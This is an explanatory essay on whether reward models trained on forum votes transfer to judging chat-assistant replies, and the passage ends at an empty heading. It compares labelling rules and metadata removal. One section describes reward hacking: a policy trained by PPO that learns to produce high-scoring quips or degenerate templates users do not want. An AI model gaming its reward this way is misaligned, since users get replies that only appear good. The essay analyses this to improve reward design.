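# Do reward models trained on online engagement carry over to conversational quality in chat assistants and other communities?

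## What the classifier is and what it would have to generalise to

A reward model is a program that takes a conversation and a possible next reply and returns a score, which is higher for replies it rates as better. Developers of chat assistants use these scores to choose between replies and to train the assistant. They usually train the reward model on a large set of comparisons made by people they pay to judge replies. Forums are a much cheaper source of data because their users already vote on and answer an enormous number of messages. A classifier can learn to predict from the text which messages got votes or answers.

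Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, built a reward model this way from Reddit, where "karma" is the name for the votes a user's posts and comments collect. They removed community names, posting times and author names, and rewrote each thread as a chat, with the original post as the user's prompt and a comment as the assistant's answer. Community names and posting times help predict votes on Reddit, but a model could rely on them as shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no bearing on quality elsewhere. Scott and Roberts reasoned that removing them would push the model towards features that "generalize across interfaces and conversational settings".

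Whether the classifier generalises depends on which of several different things "generalise" means. An engagement signal is a recorded reaction to a message, such as its upvotes, its number of replies or the length of the conversation that follows. Conversational quality is how good raters judge a reply to be in its context, so it depends on who the raters are and what they were asked. The source is the setting that supplied the engagement signals (here Reddit), and the target is the setting where someone wants to use the classifier's score. The score transfers if it agrees with human judgement in the target better than a crude rule would, such as always preferring the longer reply.

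### From votes to a score

There are two common ways to train the classifier. Scott and Roberts label each reply separately, as rewarding if its score is at least 40% of the score of the comment above it. The model outputs a probability p that the reply is rewarding. The training loss (binary cross-entropy) is −log p for a rewarding reply and −log(1 − p) for any other. If the model outputs 0.8, the loss is 0.22 for a rewarding reply and 1.61 for any other. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, and afterwards p serves as the reward.

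The other way uses pairs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, used it for DialogRPT, an older family of Reddit-trained models. They took two replies to the same context, one of which had drawn more feedback than the other. The model gives each reply an unbounded score h. Writing h⁺ for the score of the more popular reply and h⁻ for the other, the loss on one pair is

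loss = −log[ exp(h⁺) / (exp(h⁺) + exp(h⁻)) ] = log[ 1 + exp(−(h⁺ − h⁻)) ]

Gao and colleagues report example scores for two replies to the message "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). Their upvote model gives 0.171 to "Me too!" and 0.612 to a reply with a link to a free textbook. These scores are outputs of the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−h)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Inverting the function gives h of about −1.58 and 0.46, a difference of 2.03. If the textbook reply had more upvotes, the loss on this pair is about 0.12. If "Me too!" had more, the loss would be about 2.16. For a model that scored both replies equally, the loss would be 0.69 in either case.

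The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. This is useful on a forum, where a dull comment in a busy thread can easily collect more votes than a good comment in a quiet one. Anything the two replies have in common, including the popularity of the thread, cancels out. But the loss also doesn't determine how a reply in one conversation should score against a reply in another.

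Ordinary reward modelling relies mainly on the same formula. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, traces it to a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry. So a reward model trained on Reddit votes and one trained on paid raters' choices can have the same mathematical form and differ in whose preferences they learned from. The lecture also notes that preferences depend on context and framing, and that a reward model reduces many features of a reply to one number. With forum votes, those features presumably include wit, correctness and agreement with the reader, and the number alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

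Two accuracy measures recur in this field and are easy to confuse. Pairwise accuracy is the share of reply pairs in which the model scores the preferred reply higher. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 for both, but AUC usually pools replies from across the dataset, while Gao and colleagues compute pairwise accuracy on replies to the same context.

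A model can have a high AUC across threads and still be no better than chance at ranking replies within a thread. In a hypothetical pair of equal-sized threads, 90% of replies are rewarding in one and 10% in the other. A model that scores every reply in the first thread 0.9 and every reply in the second 0.1 reaches an AUC of 0.90, but its pairwise accuracy within either thread is 0.5 because it gives good and bad replies the same score. KARMA's label is relative to the parent comment, which should remove some of this effect but may not remove all of it. The comparison within a conversation is the one that matters for a chat assistant, because it has to choose a reply to a particular message.

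### From a score to a chat model

The simplest use of the reward model is to rank replies. A chat model writes several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't require retraining the chat model.

The more ambitious use is to change the chat model, which is called the policy in this role. KARMA does this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and PPO compares the score with a running estimate of what the policy usually gets on such a prompt. PPO then makes the reply's words more probable if the score was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. It also limits how far a single update can move these probabilities, because a big step based on a few samples can easily ruin the model.

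On top of this, trainers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model. From the reward they subtract

β × log( π(r|c) / π₀(r|c) )

where π(r|c) is the probability that the current policy gives to reply r in context c, π₀(r|c) is the probability under the original model, and β sets the strength. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence "KL penalty". The best possible policy under this penalty has a known form: it takes the original model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that everything sums to one.

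Scott and Roberts set β to 0.5. If their reward enters the formula as a probability between 0 and 1, a reply with a perfect score gains at most a factor of e², about 7.4, over a reply with a score of zero. This limits how far the policy can move but doesn't affect the direction, because a reply that scores 0.9 by mistake gets the same boost as one that deserves it.

### Four changes under one word

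One of KARMA's own training examples is a good test case. A Reddit user asks why people are so uncurious when most of them carry the library of Alexandria in their pocket. Under a sarcastic comment about AI and dopamine, somebody replies, "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning." The reply cleared the 40% threshold and was labelled rewarding in the training data. It is neatly put, but it offers a diagnosis without evidence and doesn't suggest what anyone might do.

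If the exchange were posted in another community on the same platform, such as a forum for cognitive scientists or one whose moderators delete answers without sources, the line might well score poorly because voters there have different habits. A classifier that works from the text alone isn't given the community's name, so only the wording of the conversation can indicate which community is voting. If the classifier has learned "short aphorisms do well" as a general rule, its prediction here will be wrong.

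A teacher whose pupils have stopped asking questions might put the same question to an assistant in a private chat. She wants something to try on Monday, so if the assistant replies with the aphorism, she has to ask again. In the chat, she is the only reader. On Reddit, the person who asked has only one vote, and the other votes come from spectators, who lose nothing if the question goes unanswered and may have come for the jokes.

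Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, argued that speakers design each utterance for specific listeners, and that listeners rely on this to work out what is meant. A Reddit reply is nominally addressed to one person, but others read it too, and a good quip is often meant for them. Scott and Roberts (2026), who also wrote the KARMA paper, describe the data more modestly in a related paper, *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, where they call Reddit conversations "a proxy to group conversations".

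Recasting a thread as a chat does not solve this problem, because it changes only the layout of the text and the label still comes from spectators. A smaller mismatch is that KARMA's reward model uses sibling comments, the rival replies under the same parent, as part of its context, and a private chat has none. A private chat also has no votes, so anyone who wants an engagement signal from it must find another one. The method in *WildReward* (2026), for instance, takes its label from the user's next message.

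Researchers who collect ratings face the same split between the person in the conversation and the people watching it. In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (2023), participants played a moderated user, talked to a moderator bot and then completed a survey. Four other people per conversation answered the survey after only reading the exchange. *Online vs Offline* (2024) compares both kinds of rating for empathetic chatbots and recommends prioritising the participants' own. "Human ratings" in the target can therefore come from participants or from readers, and a forum-trained score might agree with the readers but miss what the participants wanted.

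The author of the reply can also change, from a person to a language model. In a set of forum votes, someone thought each reply was worth posting, so some kinds of failure rarely appear. A language model could write "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made learning way easier than distraction", which keeps the rhythm of the original but reverses its meaning. Few people would post that, so a classifier trained on the votes would have few examples of this failure to learn from.

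Gao and colleagues deal with this openly. They split the probability that a reply is both preferred and human-like into two factors:

P(preferred, human-like | c) = P(preferred | human-like, c) × P(human-like | c)

Votes on human comments can only inform the first factor, which assumes that the reply is human-like. For the second, they trained a separate classifier to tell human replies from random or machine-generated ones. KARMA has no second term. The quip could lose value even if a machine repeated it word for word, because "AI didn't kill curiosity" sounds a little self-serving from an AI.

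The last change is that the score, which had been used to grade replies people wrote for other reasons, becomes a training target, so the policy learns to write more of whatever scores well. If quips of the form "X didn't kill Y, it just made Z easier" score well, PPO will make them more common, including in answers to practical questions such as how to file a tax return.

*Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) examines this problem in humour. Its training environment puts two models into everyday situations, such as sorting a supply closet, and bases the reward on an audience model's estimate of how likely laughter is. The challenge is to reward humour without rewarding superficial substitutes for it. The paper judges any fix by whether it removes the shortcut and whether it keeps the behaviour the reward was meant to encourage. A filter that blocked every aphorism would remove the shortcut, but it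 would also block quips that were the right reply.

### Why one success does not carry over

The classifier approximates P(label | c, r), the probability of a good label given context c and reply r, for the contexts, replies and voters in its source data. A new community brings different contexts and somewhat different voters. A private chat changes what the label means, because a different kind of person judges the reply from a different position. Having a machine write the replies changes which replies occur, and training the machine against the classifier's score makes its replies depend on that score.

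If the classifier overrates quips, a test on unseen subreddits may not catch this, because spectators in many subreddits tend to upvote quips. The flaw could even raise the classifier's test score. Adding more communities doesn't help, because spectators vote in those too. Only judgements by people in the position of the person being replied to could expose the problem.

If the replies those people judged were all human-written, agreement with them would not settle the authorship question, and none of the replies would have included the reversed aphorism.

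The effect of turning the classifier from a measuring instrument into a training target is harder to see, because the classifier and the replies can start out exactly the same. The classifier's average error is a poor guide to its errors on the replies it scores highest, and training pushes the policy towards those replies. Suppose one in every thousand of a model's replies follows a degenerate template that no user would want but that the classifier scores near the top. In an ordinary evaluation, the template hardly changes the accuracy figure. If a developer instead draws 1,000 replies to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that at least one follows the template, in which case a template reply will probably be kept. PPO does not literally search through 1,000 candidates, but it applies the same kind of pressure over many updates.

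Failure in one community also doesn't show that a classifier will fail elsewhere. It might predict votes badly in a subreddit with strict sourcing rules and still work reasonably well in casual chat, where nobody expects a citation. Scott and Roberts rely on a similar idea when they discard information that would help on Reddit, hoping for a score that is more useful elsewhere.

Training a policy on ordinary chat prompts makes all of these changes at once. There is no subreddit or audience, a machine writes the replies, and the policy is trained to raise the score. Whether the resulting model improves or declines, that result alone cannot show which of these changes the score generalises to.

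## Turning votes and replies into a quality label

According to Gao and colleagues, Stoddard (2015) found that good comments on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology news forum, tend to get more votes than bad ones, but that posts of similar quality can end up with very different counts. Anyone who trains a classifier on votes therefore needs a rule for turning counts into labels, and that rule partly determines which replies the classifier learns to score highly.

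### What else moves a vote count

Votes and replies depend heavily on when a comment is posted. When Gao and colleagues compared Reddit comments under the same parent, the earlier ones tended to have more upvotes and replies. *Top Comment or Flop Comment?* (Risch and Krestel, 2020) reports the same pattern in 61 million reader comments on the website of the Guardian, a British newspaper. The paper attributes this to exposure, since the site showed the oldest comments directly under the article and most readers never went past the first page.

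Differences in exposure can easily reverse a ranking of comments by votes. If 1,000 people see a comment and 3% of them upvote it, it gets 30 votes. If only 100 people see a later comment and 15% upvote it, it gets 15. The later comment gets half as many votes even though its readers are five times as likely to upvote it.

Thread size has a similar effect, since a small fraction of Reddit's threads receives most of the votes and replies.

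Earlier votes also influence later ones, because Reddit shows comment scores to everyone. Muchnik and colleagues (2013) found that a high score makes further upvotes more likely, an effect known as herding. Gao and colleagues also cite experiments that Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran in an artificial cultural market as evidence that social influence distorts the link between popularity and quality. Two equally good comments can end up with different scores because the first few readers of one happened to upvote it.

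KARMA's text-only model doesn't take posting times as input, but posting time still affects its labels. A one-line quip takes seconds to write and a researched answer may take an hour, so quips will often be among the early comments that collect the most votes. A model trained on those votes could learn to prefer the style of a fast reply.

### Four labelling rules

KARMA sets the threshold for a reply at 40% of the parent comment's score. Scott and Roberts chose this to adjust for community size. A score of 50 may be high in a small subreddit and ordinary in a huge one, but the parent comment's score probably differs between the two in the same way. The rule doesn't account for when the reply appeared or how many people saw it.

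Gao and colleagues built DialogRPT's training data from pairs of replies instead. The two replies must share a context and have appeared within an hour of each other, which removes much of the advantage of being early. The winner must also lead by a minimum gap in both points and percentile rank, so that a stray vote can't decide the label. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes can only be the loser in a pair. These conditions exclude a lot of data, but two years of Reddit (2011 and 2012) still gave 40.7 million pairs for upvotes alone. Earlier replies keep some advantage within the hour, and the one-hour limit doesn't address herding.

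Stanford researchers used the order of posting in a different way for Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of 385,000 pairs of answers to questions in 18 subreddits. A pair enters the dataset only if the later comment has the higher score. An early comment with more votes may simply have had more readers, but a late comment that overtakes it has won despite that handicap. (One line of the dataset's documentation states the rule the wrong way round, but the rest of the documentation, including the definitions of the data fields, agrees on this version.)

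SHP includes only posts with at least 10 points and comments with at least 2, so every comment has had at least one upvote. It excludes comments by moderators and by the person who asked the question. The SHP team also picked subreddits where it expected users to value helpful answers with some objective basis, such as AskCulinary and AskScience. The documentation acknowledges that herding is still a problem, and that models trained on SHP may not generalise to settings where people vote without seeing the current score. Raters who compare two chatbot replies usually don't see a score.

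The last of the four rules uses the logarithm of the votes. Developers have applied it to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. An answer's label is

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

and an answer with a negative vote count gets −1. Training pairs then consist of two answers to the same question with different labels. The logarithm compresses the long tail, so answers with 800 and 1,000 upvotes both get a 10 and don't form a pair. Rounding produces some odd results at the bottom of the scale, where 10 upvotes give a 3 and 11 give a 4.

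This rule does not correct for time, but it is the only one of the four that gives extra weight to the opinion of the asker, whose position is closest to that of a chat user. Acceptance counts as much as doubling the votes. Reddit has no equivalent of the accept button, so a Reddit version of the rule loses its most useful part.

### One thread under all four rules

The following invented thread shows how far the rules can disagree. Someone posts, "My tomato seedlings keep falling over. What am I doing wrong?" The post gets 60 points and five direct replies. KARMA's rule uses the parent comment's score, but Scott and Roberts don't say what to do when a reply sits directly under the post, so the table uses the post's score instead. For the logarithmic rule, the table subtracts the one point that Reddit gives every new comment.

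| Reply | Posted after | Points | KARMA label | Logarithmic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They've fainted. Stop reading them the news." | 5 minutes | 80 | rewarding | 6 |
| "Not enough light. Lower the lamp." | 20 minutes | 30 | rewarding | 5 |
| "Mine do this too." | 40 minutes | 12 | not rewarding | 4 |
| "Is the stem dark and pinched at the soil? Then it's rot, and more light won't help." | 6 hours | 36 | rewarding | 5 |
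| A full guide to telling rot from lack of light, with a remedy for each | 2 days | 1 | not rewarding | 0 |

KARMA's threshold is 24 points (40% of the question's 60), so the joke, the lamp advice and the rot diagnosis all get the same passing label. If the question had reached 100 points, the threshold would have been 40, and the lamp advice and the diagnosis would have failed with the same votes.

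DialogRPT's rule can pair only the three replies from the first hour, because the diagnosis came more than four hours too late. Gao and colleagues don't give the size of their minimum gap, but if ten points is enough, the joke ranks above both the lamp advice and the commiseration ("Mine do this too"), and the lamp advice ranks above the commiseration.

The SHP rule excludes the joke because it was both the earliest reply and the highest-scoring one. Only the diagnosis outscored any earlier replies, beating the lamp advice by 36 to 30 and the commiseration by 36 to 12. A classifier trained on these pairs would learn to score a careful diagnosis higher, while one trained on the DialogRPT pairs from the same thread would learn to score a joke higher.

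The logarithmic rule gives the diagnosis and the lamp advice the same label and the joke a higher one. If this were Stack Exchange and the asker had accepted the diagnosis, its label would rise to 6, the same as the joke's.

The full guide is arguably the best reply in the thread, but none of the rules can rate it highly because nobody voted on it. DialogRPT's and SHP's rules at least leave it out of the training data. The logarithmic rule ranks it below the reply "Mine do this too," and KARMA's rule labels it a failure.

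A win-or-lose label also discards the margin of victory. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, give an example from SHP in which someone asks whether other people cut the sugar in recipes, and four comments have 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. A bare label treats 15 against 14 as just as decisive as 101 against 9. Cho and colleagues replace it with an estimated probability that the first comment is better:

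(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

where v₁ and v₂ are the vote counts and c sets how strongly the estimate leans towards an even split when there are few votes. With c = 1, the pair with 101 and 9 votes gets 0.91 and the pair with 15 and 14 gets 0.52. They tested this with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chat model on pairs without a separate reward model. In an automated comparison on SHP prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bare labels beat its own starting point 42.1% of the time, and one trained on the softer labels did so 51.8% of the time. For a smaller model the difference was within the margin of error.

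The formula treats each vote as a choice between the two comments, but a Reddit user can upvote both or see only one. If the comment with 101 votes had ten times as many readers, the estimate of 0.91 reflects that exposure and overstates how certain we can be that readers preferred it. SHP's documentation suggests the cruder fix of keeping only pairs where the winner has at least double the loser's score. For a model trained on AskCulinary, this improved accuracy on most of the test pairs even though it left less training data.

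### KARMA's rule at the edges

Every Reddit comment starts with 1 point, and its score is that point plus upvotes minus downvotes. This scoring produces some strange labels when the parent's score is very low, very high or negative.

| Parent's points | Threshold | Reply's points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 (no votes) | rewarding |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 (one downvote) | not rewarding |
| 500 | 200 | 150 | not rewarding |
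| −10 | −4 | −3 | rewarding |

A reply that nobody voted on counts as rewarding whenever its parent has 1 or 2 points, so in quiet threads the label mostly records whether anyone downvoted the reply. In busy threads it records whether the reply was very popular, and a reply that 149 more people upvoted than downvoted can still fail. Under an unpopular parent, a reply can pass even though most of the people who voted on it downvoted it. The classifier is trained on the same "rewarding" label in all of these situations and has to predict it from whatever the replies' text has in common.

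Scott and Roberts don't report how often such cases occur or whether they treated zero and negative parents separately. Parents with 1 or 2 points are presumably common, because a small share of threads gets most of the votes. However, the KARMA dataset includes only posts with several substantive responses, which may exclude some of the quietest threads. A minimum score like SHP's would have removed both unvoted and disliked replies.

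They also leave out the class balance, meaning the share of replies that count as rewarding. This matters because an accuracy of 70% is poor if 70% of the replies belong to one class. The results they do give put limits on the share. On held-out comments, the model had an accuracy of 0.708 and an F1 of 0.7166. F1 combines precision (how many of the replies that the model marks as rewarding really are) with recall (how many of the rewarding replies it finds), and the formula is

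F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors)

where TP is the share of all replies that are rewarding and that the model correctly marks as such. The errors make up 29.2% of the replies, so TP must be about 37%. If the F1 refers to the rewarding class, the true share of rewarding replies lies between 37% (if the model missed none of them) and 66% (if every error was a miss).

Always guessing the more common class would therefore be right at most 66% of the time, so the model learned something about votes. The F1 score is weaker evidence of this, because a program that marked every reply as rewarding would match it if 56% of the replies were rewarding.

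### Votes and replies reward different things

Even with a perfect correction for time and thread size, we would still have to choose which reaction to count. Gao and colleagues recorded three for each comment: upvotes minus downvotes, the number of direct replies, and the length of the longest conversation that followed. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely these agree. It is 1 if two measures put comments in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The number of replies and the length of the conversation correlate at 0.86, but net upvotes correlate with them at only 0.35 and 0.33, respectively.

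Gao and colleagues trained a separate model for each signal on the Reddit pairs from 2011 and 2012, then measured each model's pairwise accuracy on all three signals using pairs from 2013.

| Trained on | Tested on replies | Tested on conversation length | Tested on upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 0.764 | 0.693 | 0.601 |
| Conversation length | 0.749 | 0.701 | 0.588 |
| Upvotes | 0.659 | 0.602 | 0.683 |

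A model trained on reply counts predicts upvotes with an accuracy of 0.601, compared with 0.683 for one trained on upvotes. Chance is 0.5, so the reply-count model keeps a little over half of the upvote model's advantage (0.101 out of 0.183). It is only slightly better than a very crude baseline, which reached 0.571. For that baseline, Gao and colleagues gave each word the average upvote ranking of the comments that contained it, then scored a reply by averaging over its words. A large part of the signal is therefore lost when a model trained on one reaction has to predict another, even on the same website, with the same kind of users and human authors.

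Vocabulary explains some of this. Questions, with words such as "why", "how" and "who", tend to start longer conversations. Words that address a broad audience, such as "anyone" and "guys", are associated with a higher number of direct replies. For the message "I love NLP!", the reply-count model scores "Can you tell me how it works?" at 0.644 and a reply offering a free textbook at 0.319. The upvote model reverses the order, scoring the question at 0.348 and the textbook reply at 0.612.

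The Guardian comments show the same split between upvotes and replies. Risch and Krestel quote a comment about Brexiters turning Britain into a second-rate country, which got 2,615 upvotes and 3 replies. Another reader asked why some people are so strongly against gay marriage and got 82 upvotes and 20 replies. When Risch and Krestel sorted 1,500 engaging comments into types, they found that jokes often attract upvotes but rarely replies, and that requests for other people's opinions do the opposite.

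This doesn't show that one signal is right and the others wrong. The asker with the fallen seedlings might welcome the question about the stem, because answering it would lead to a better diagnosis. But a model trained to produce long conversations could learn to withhold the diagnosis and keep asking questions. A long exchange can mean that the person was interested or that the problem was still unsolved, and engagement signals from chat products have the same ambiguity.

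### Whether engagement matches quality on its home site

Stoddard's result gives some reason to trust votes. So does Lampe and Resnick's (2004) finding, cited by Risch and Krestel, that users generally agree about which comments are of high or low quality. If that holds widely, votes should reflect a shared judgement, though with noise.

The Guardian data suggest that the common judgement isn't always about quality. Risch and Krestel corrected for exposure more carefully than most. They took the first ten comments under each article, calculated each one's share of the upvotes those ten received, and compared that share only with the shares of comments in the same position under other articles. Under articles about politics, the most engaging comments mentioned Labour more often, and the Tories less often, than the least engaging ones. In a survey after the 2017 election, 73% of the Guardian's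 readers had voted Labour and 8% Tory. The correction removed the advantage of an early position but left the readers' politics in the label. A classifier trained on it could learn that praise for Labour makes a good comment, which would presumably be wrong on a conservative newspaper's website.

Length was another strong influence. Comments in the most upvoted group averaged 76 words, against 44 in the least upvoted. A program using only length could distinguish the top 10% from the bottom 10% with an accuracy of 0.61, while Risch and Krestel's neural network reached 0.71. Length alone therefore gave about half of the network's improvement over chance. Longer comments may well be better on average, since they have room for reasons and evidence. But a score that mainly tracks length would add little in a chat assistant, because a developer can count words without a reward model.

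Length was much less useful for predicting upvotes on Reddit, where Gao and colleagues' length baseline scored 0.531 and DialogRPT scored 0.683. The Reddit and Guardian tests aren't directly comparable, because the Guardian test used only extreme cases and took them from different discussions. Still, DialogRPT clearly learned something about upvotes beyond length, though it could be humour or agreement as easily as helpfulness.

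SHP's documentation warns that the preferred answer in a pair is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments give no source. It names AskHistorians as an exception, because moderators there expect citations. This moderation also shapes the labels, since voters choose only among the answers that moderators leave up. A classifier trained on those votes gets few examples of confident, unsourced answers, so it may never learn to score them lower.

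Other researchers have asked people to judge quality directly instead of using votes. In *Finding Good Conversations Online*, Napoles, Tetreault and colleagues (2017) looked for engaging, respectful and/or informative threads under Yahoo News articles. According to the description published with their data, trained professional editors and untrained crowd workers coded 2,400 threads on three dimensions and 9,200 comments on six.

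In a companion paper, *Automatically Identifying Good Conversations Online (Yes, They Do Exist!)*, Napoles, Pappu and Tetreault (2017) trained a model to identify good threads, which reached an F1 of 0.73 on the news comments and 0.91 on debate forums. So a model can learn to predict human judgements of conversational quality from online discussions, at least when people supply the labels. These results don't show whether a model could learn the same thing from votes. Engagement is only one of the three qualities in the definition, and a thread can be respectful and informative without many people reacting to it. It is hard to call the Brexit comment with 2,615 upvotes respectful or informative, and it drew only three replies.

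### Why a bad label looks like failed transfer

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on Reddit upvotes, and it picks the more upvoted reply in 68% of held-out Reddit pairs. In a private chat assistant, it matches users' choices in only 57% of pairs. The developer can't tell from this drop whether the classifier failed to transfer, because the 68% measures agreement with upvotes, and the developer doesn't know how well the classifier agreed with human judgement on Reddit.

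Say that votes and careful raters agree on 70% of the Reddit pairs. If the classifier's mistakes about votes are unrelated to the votes' mistakes about quality, it agrees with the raters when both steps are right or both are wrong:

0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30 ≈ 0.57

In this case the classifier also scored 57% on Reddit, so its performance did not drop on the chat assistant. The weakness was already in the label.

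The same two Reddit figures also allow a much better classifier. Imagine that the votes go wrong purely at random, through accidents of timing and early votes. A model trained on enough data can average out random errors and learn the pattern underneath. If it agreed with the raters on 95% of pairs, its accuracy on the noisy votes would be

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68

which is exactly what the developer measured. This time the fall to 57% in the chat assistant is a real and severe failure of transfer. Real vote errors are partly random and partly systematic, like the Guardian readers' preference for Labour, so the truth could lie anywhere between these cases or even outside them.

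If the label was bad, the developer should change the labelling rule or choose another signal, and a better label would also help on Reddit. If the label was good but the score failed to transfer, cleaner Reddit votes won't help much, and the developer needs judgements from chat users. To find out which happened, the developer has to show people pairs of Reddit replies without the vote counts, ask them the same question the chat users were asked, and compare their choices with both the votes and the classifier.

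## Removing community information and testing on unseen communities

After choosing a label, a developer still has to choose the classifier's inputs. Scott and Roberts trained two versions of KARMA's reward model, one with the community's name and the posting time and one without, so their results give some idea of how useful that information is.

Scott and Roberts took about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, after filtering out explicit, non-text and non-English content. The comments come from 14,000 communities, an average of about 29 comments and six posts per community. The classifier combines LLaMA 1B, a small language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, with a small neural network that takes the language model's final internal state and outputs the probability that a reply is rewarding. They trained all the weights in both models.

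Each input contains the post, the reply, the comment directly above the reply (formatted as an earlier chat turn), and some of the rival replies. For the quip about AI and curiosity, the rival reply makes nearly the same point.

On held-out comments, the text-only version had an accuracy of 0.708 and an AUC of 0.750. Adding the community's name and the date and time of posting raised the AUC to 0.772, so the text-only version keeps about 92% of the other version's advantage over chance. Because Scott and Roberts added these details together, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the name.

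### Why hide the name?

Scott and Roberts removed the name and the time so that the classifier couldn't use them as shortcuts to predict karma without judging how well a reply fits the conversation. The chat models they trained against the metadata version were worse in several respects. But their claim that the metadata lets a reward model "largely bypass pragmatic reasoning" is hard to judge from a difference of 0.022 in AUC. They don't report a third classifier given only the name and time, which would show how well those predict karma without the text.

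It helps to separate two ways in which a community's name can improve predictions. Write x for the conversation, r for the reply and g for the community. The log-odds that a reply is rewarding can then be split into three parts:

log-odds = q(x, r) + a(g) + d(g, x, r)

Here q is the part that voters everywhere agree on, a(g) is how easily replies pass in community g regardless of their content, and d is local taste.

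The pass rate a(g) is a clear example of a shortcut. Replies without votes often pass under KARMA's rule in quiet threads, so quiet communities probably have high pass rates. The community's name would help the classifier predict these rates, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between two replies to the same message.

But hiding the community's name doesn't remove this shortcut and could make it worse. Suppose 70% of replies pass in a quiet knitting forum and 40% pass in a large news forum. A text-only classifier can reduce its loss by learning that "yarn" and "purl" predict a pass. A classifier that is also given the name could attribute the difference to the forum instead of to those words.

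Gao and colleagues trained DialogRPT on pairs of replies from the same thread. This avoids the problem without using the community's name, because a(g) cancels along with everything else the two replies share. A developer who prefers KARMA's yes-or-no labels could instead give each community its own adjustable constant during training and discard the constants afterwards.

### The community is still in the text

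A classifier can often identify a community from the words its members use. In *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, Tran and Ostendorf (2016) trained models to classify threads as coming from one of eight subreddits or "other". Their best model kept only 854 common or distinctive words and replaced every other word with its part of speech. It was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing and about 71% for a model of the thread's topics. Each thread had at least 100 comments, so the model had far more text than KARMA's classifier gets. In *Style Matters! Investigating Linguistic Style in Online Communities* (2022), a classifier using style alone identified nine communities from Reddit, Voat and 4chan with over 95% accuracy.

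A single post can be enough to identify the community it came from. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the subreddit from the post alone. Its F1 was 96% for r/childfree, 94% for r/flying and 68% for r/AskHistorians, but only 31% for r/Conservative. The result also depends on which other subreddits are in the group. r/geopolitics appears in both a science group and a politics group, and its F1 was 95% in the first but 40% in the second. KARMA's classifier also receives the parent comment and rival replies, which should make the task easier.

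Users also sometimes name the subreddit. Kumar and colleagues discarded posts and comments that contained the word "Reddit" or mentioned a user by name. Scott and Roberts do not describe a filter like this.

Matching a community's style is also associated with approval. Tran and Ostendorf found a positive rank correlation between a thread's stylistic similarity to its subreddit and its karma in all eight subreddits, from 0.13 in r/fitness to 0.53 in r/politics. For topic similarity, the correlation was mostly negative or close to zero. A classifier that is given the rival replies could learn that replies that sound like the others do well. That rule might carry over to an unfamiliar subreddit, but a private chat has no other replies to compare with.

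To measure how much of this information reaches KARMA's score, researchers can use a probe, a simple model trained on another model's internal states. They would freeze the trained classifier, run it on comments from perhaps 50 large communities, and save the internal state that feeds the scoring network. They would then train a linear probe to predict the community from that state and test it on new threads. With equal numbers of comments from each community, chance accuracy would be 2%. They should also train the same kind of probe on word counts and on the internal states of LLaMA 1B before its Reddit training.

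A high score would show that information about the community remains after its name is removed, but not that the classifier uses it, because a language model's internal state contains the topic of a text whether or not the task requires it. Stronger evidence of use would be that the community became easier to predict after the Reddit training than before. A low score would be less conclusive than a high one, since a more complex probe might succeed where a linear one fails.

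Researchers could test whether the score depends on the community by putting the same answers under two versions of a question, one in the vocabulary of a knitting forum and one in that of a news forum. If the knitting version raises the score of every answer by a similar amount, the classifier is probably using the forum's pass rate. If the change in vocabulary reverses which of two answers scores higher, and voters in the two forums differ in the same direction, the classifier has learned something about what each forum prefers.

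### Why keep it?

If communities want different things, a judge needs to know the community to judge correctly. In *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, Horne, Adalı and Sikdar (2017) found that the features of high-scoring comments differ across 11 popular subreddits. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) reports the same for six subreddits, controlling for topic and timing.

More recent work shows that the same feature can raise a model's prediction in one community and lower it in another. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and trained models to separate comments above the 95th percentile of their subreddit's scores from comments below the 70th. They used SHAP, which divides a model's prediction into contributions from each feature. Supportive and polite language contributed +0.121 towards a prediction of "valued"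 in advice communities but −0.056 in gaming ones. Words such as "I" and "my" contributed +0.098 in advice and −0.070 in science. These figures measure how features contributed to a model's predictions, so they don't prove that voters cared about the features themselves.

The best that a text-only classifier can do is average over the communities that the text might have come from:

P(rewarding | x, r) = Σ P(g | x, r) × P(rewarding | g, x, r)

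where the sum runs over all communities g. Take a reply that begins "The same thing happened to me last year", and suppose it would pass 70% of the time in an advice forum and 30% of the time in a science forum. If the text fits both forums equally well, the classifier should output 0.50. If the wording makes the advice forum 90% likely, it should output 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

So a text-only classifier isn't neutral, and would tend to score a private chat about a sick dog by the standards of pet forums. This could be useful where the standards follow from the subject, as with caution about medicines. It is less welcome in politics, where someone who asks about abortion in one camp's vocabulary might get the answer that camp would upvote.

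### How much local taste is there?

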